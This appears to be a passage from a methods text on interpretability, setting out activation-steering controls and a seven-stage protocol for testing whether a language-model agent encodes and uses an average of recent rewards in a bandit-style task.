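To test whether the agent uses a reward average, the analyst shifts the activations and checks for behaviour that a higher reward rate would cause but a later time would not. Refusing to pay a fee to move is a poor test, because an agent may refuse either in a rich period or near the end of an episode, when it can't earn the fee back. The choices in the table separate reward rate from time better.

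| Choice | Effect of a higher recent reward rate | Effect of more elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Move to new options at no cost | Less likely | No change, or more likely if the agent leaves after a set number of actions |
| Pay 10 units to double all later rewards | More likely | Less likely |
| Report how many actions it has taken | No change | Higher number |

The second choice works because the purchase breaks even after 50 actions at a reward rate of 0.20 but after 200 at a rate of 0.05. For the first two choices, expected future reward would predict the same effects as the reward rate, so ruling it out requires another task, such as the one where a light shows whether an action can be rewarded.

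The agent must respond to its rewards. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) let language models choose between two options that paid equally often. The models almost always began with the first option, and early wins made them persist. With one setting of Gemini-2.5, the share of choices going to the first option had a standard deviation of 0.44 between runs, compared with 0.18 for people, so many runs stuck mostly to one option. In an agent like that, a failed intervention would be weak evidence about its activations.

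The probe's weight vector is a poor direction for the shift because it also contains weights that only cancel noise. Mehrafarin and Konstas found a median cosine similarity of 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen between their probes' weights and the direction in which the activations of the two classes differed. For a reward average, a better direction is the vector u obtained by regressing the activations on the reward average and position together. Adding (0.20 - 0.05)u then moves the agent from a lean to a rich estimate and keeps the shift within the natural range.

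Any large enough change can disturb a network, so the analyst needs control shifts. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) compares its direction with a random vector of the same length. For the agent, a second control is a shift of equal size along the position direction. Balcells and colleagues replaced the hidden-state probabilities in the activations at the last ten tokens, and the model's predictions moved towards those that the new probabilities implied. As a more specific control, they inserted random probabilities, which did not move the predictions towards the same target.

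Their interventions worked best in the final third of the layers. When they shifted activations in an early layer, later layers often restored the original information, so a failed intervention in one layer doesn't refute the claim.

Mehta and Datta found no reliable effect when they shifted activations along the direction that separated runs with and without the plan. At the lowest strength, the success rate over five runs of 30 tasks was 56.0% with the shift and 54.7% without it. The rate was 8.9 points higher with the shift in the first three runs and 10.0 points lower in the last two. Task success also depends on much besides the plan, so testing a choice that the hypothesis makes a specific prediction about takes fewer trials. For example, an experiment needs about 93 independent offers with the shift and 93 without to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, a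 fall from 50% to 30% in how often the agent moves.

### A protocol for the agent with irregular pay

The claim is that one layer carries an average of recent rewards just before each action, that this average isn't merely a function of time, and that the agent uses it to decide whether to move on.

1. **Record.** Run the agent for 1,000 actions in each of 80 runs, arranged in mirrored pairs, so that one run of each pair is rich whenever the other is lean. Vary the lengths of the periods between pairs, make rewards independent of actions and give all reward messages the same length. Save the activations, rewards, actions, step numbers and token positions. Use 20 pairs for fitting, ten for choosing the layer and learning rate, and ten for the final test. If the reward average still correlates with step number, the design has failed and the later stages can't support a verdict.

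2. **Check the behaviour.** At randomly chosen steps, copy a run and offer the copy a free move to new options. The original run continues without the offer, so its rewards stay independent of its actions. If the copies move no more often in lean periods than in rich ones at the same steps, this refutes the claim that the agent uses a reward average for this decision. The layer might still carry one.

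3. **Check the method.** Plant a reward average and a position signal in the recorded activations. If the analysis misses the first or accepts the second, the method has failed, and the claim remains untested.

4. **Decode.** On the ten final pairs, measure how much the activations improve on a baseline with a separate mean for each step, the last reward, the time since the last reward and the last action. Test the gain against redrawn rewards. No gain refutes the claim for linear codes in this layer, down to the smallest planted average that stage 3 detected.

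5. **Change the history.** Present the two matched histories of 100 actions. The probe's reading should be higher when the rewards came late. If the two readings are equal, the probe was relying on something the histories share, such as total reward or the time since the last reward, and the claim fails.

6. **Change the position.** Put 500 tokens of filler in front of each history. If this moves the reading about as much as rearranging the rewards did, the component is at least partly a measure of position, and the claim fails as stated.

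7. **Intervene.** Shift the activations from a lean to a rich estimate at the moment of the offer, in several layers from the chosen one onwards. The agent should move less often, and its report of how many actions it has taken should stay the same. If the random and position shifts have the same effect, or the reported count rises as well, the result does not support the claim. If no layer gives an effect although the trial was large enough to detect one, this counts against the claim that the agent uses the average.

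An agent that passes all seven stages carries a recent reward average and uses it. If it fails only the intervention stage, the layer contains the average, but there is no evidence that the average affects the decision to move.
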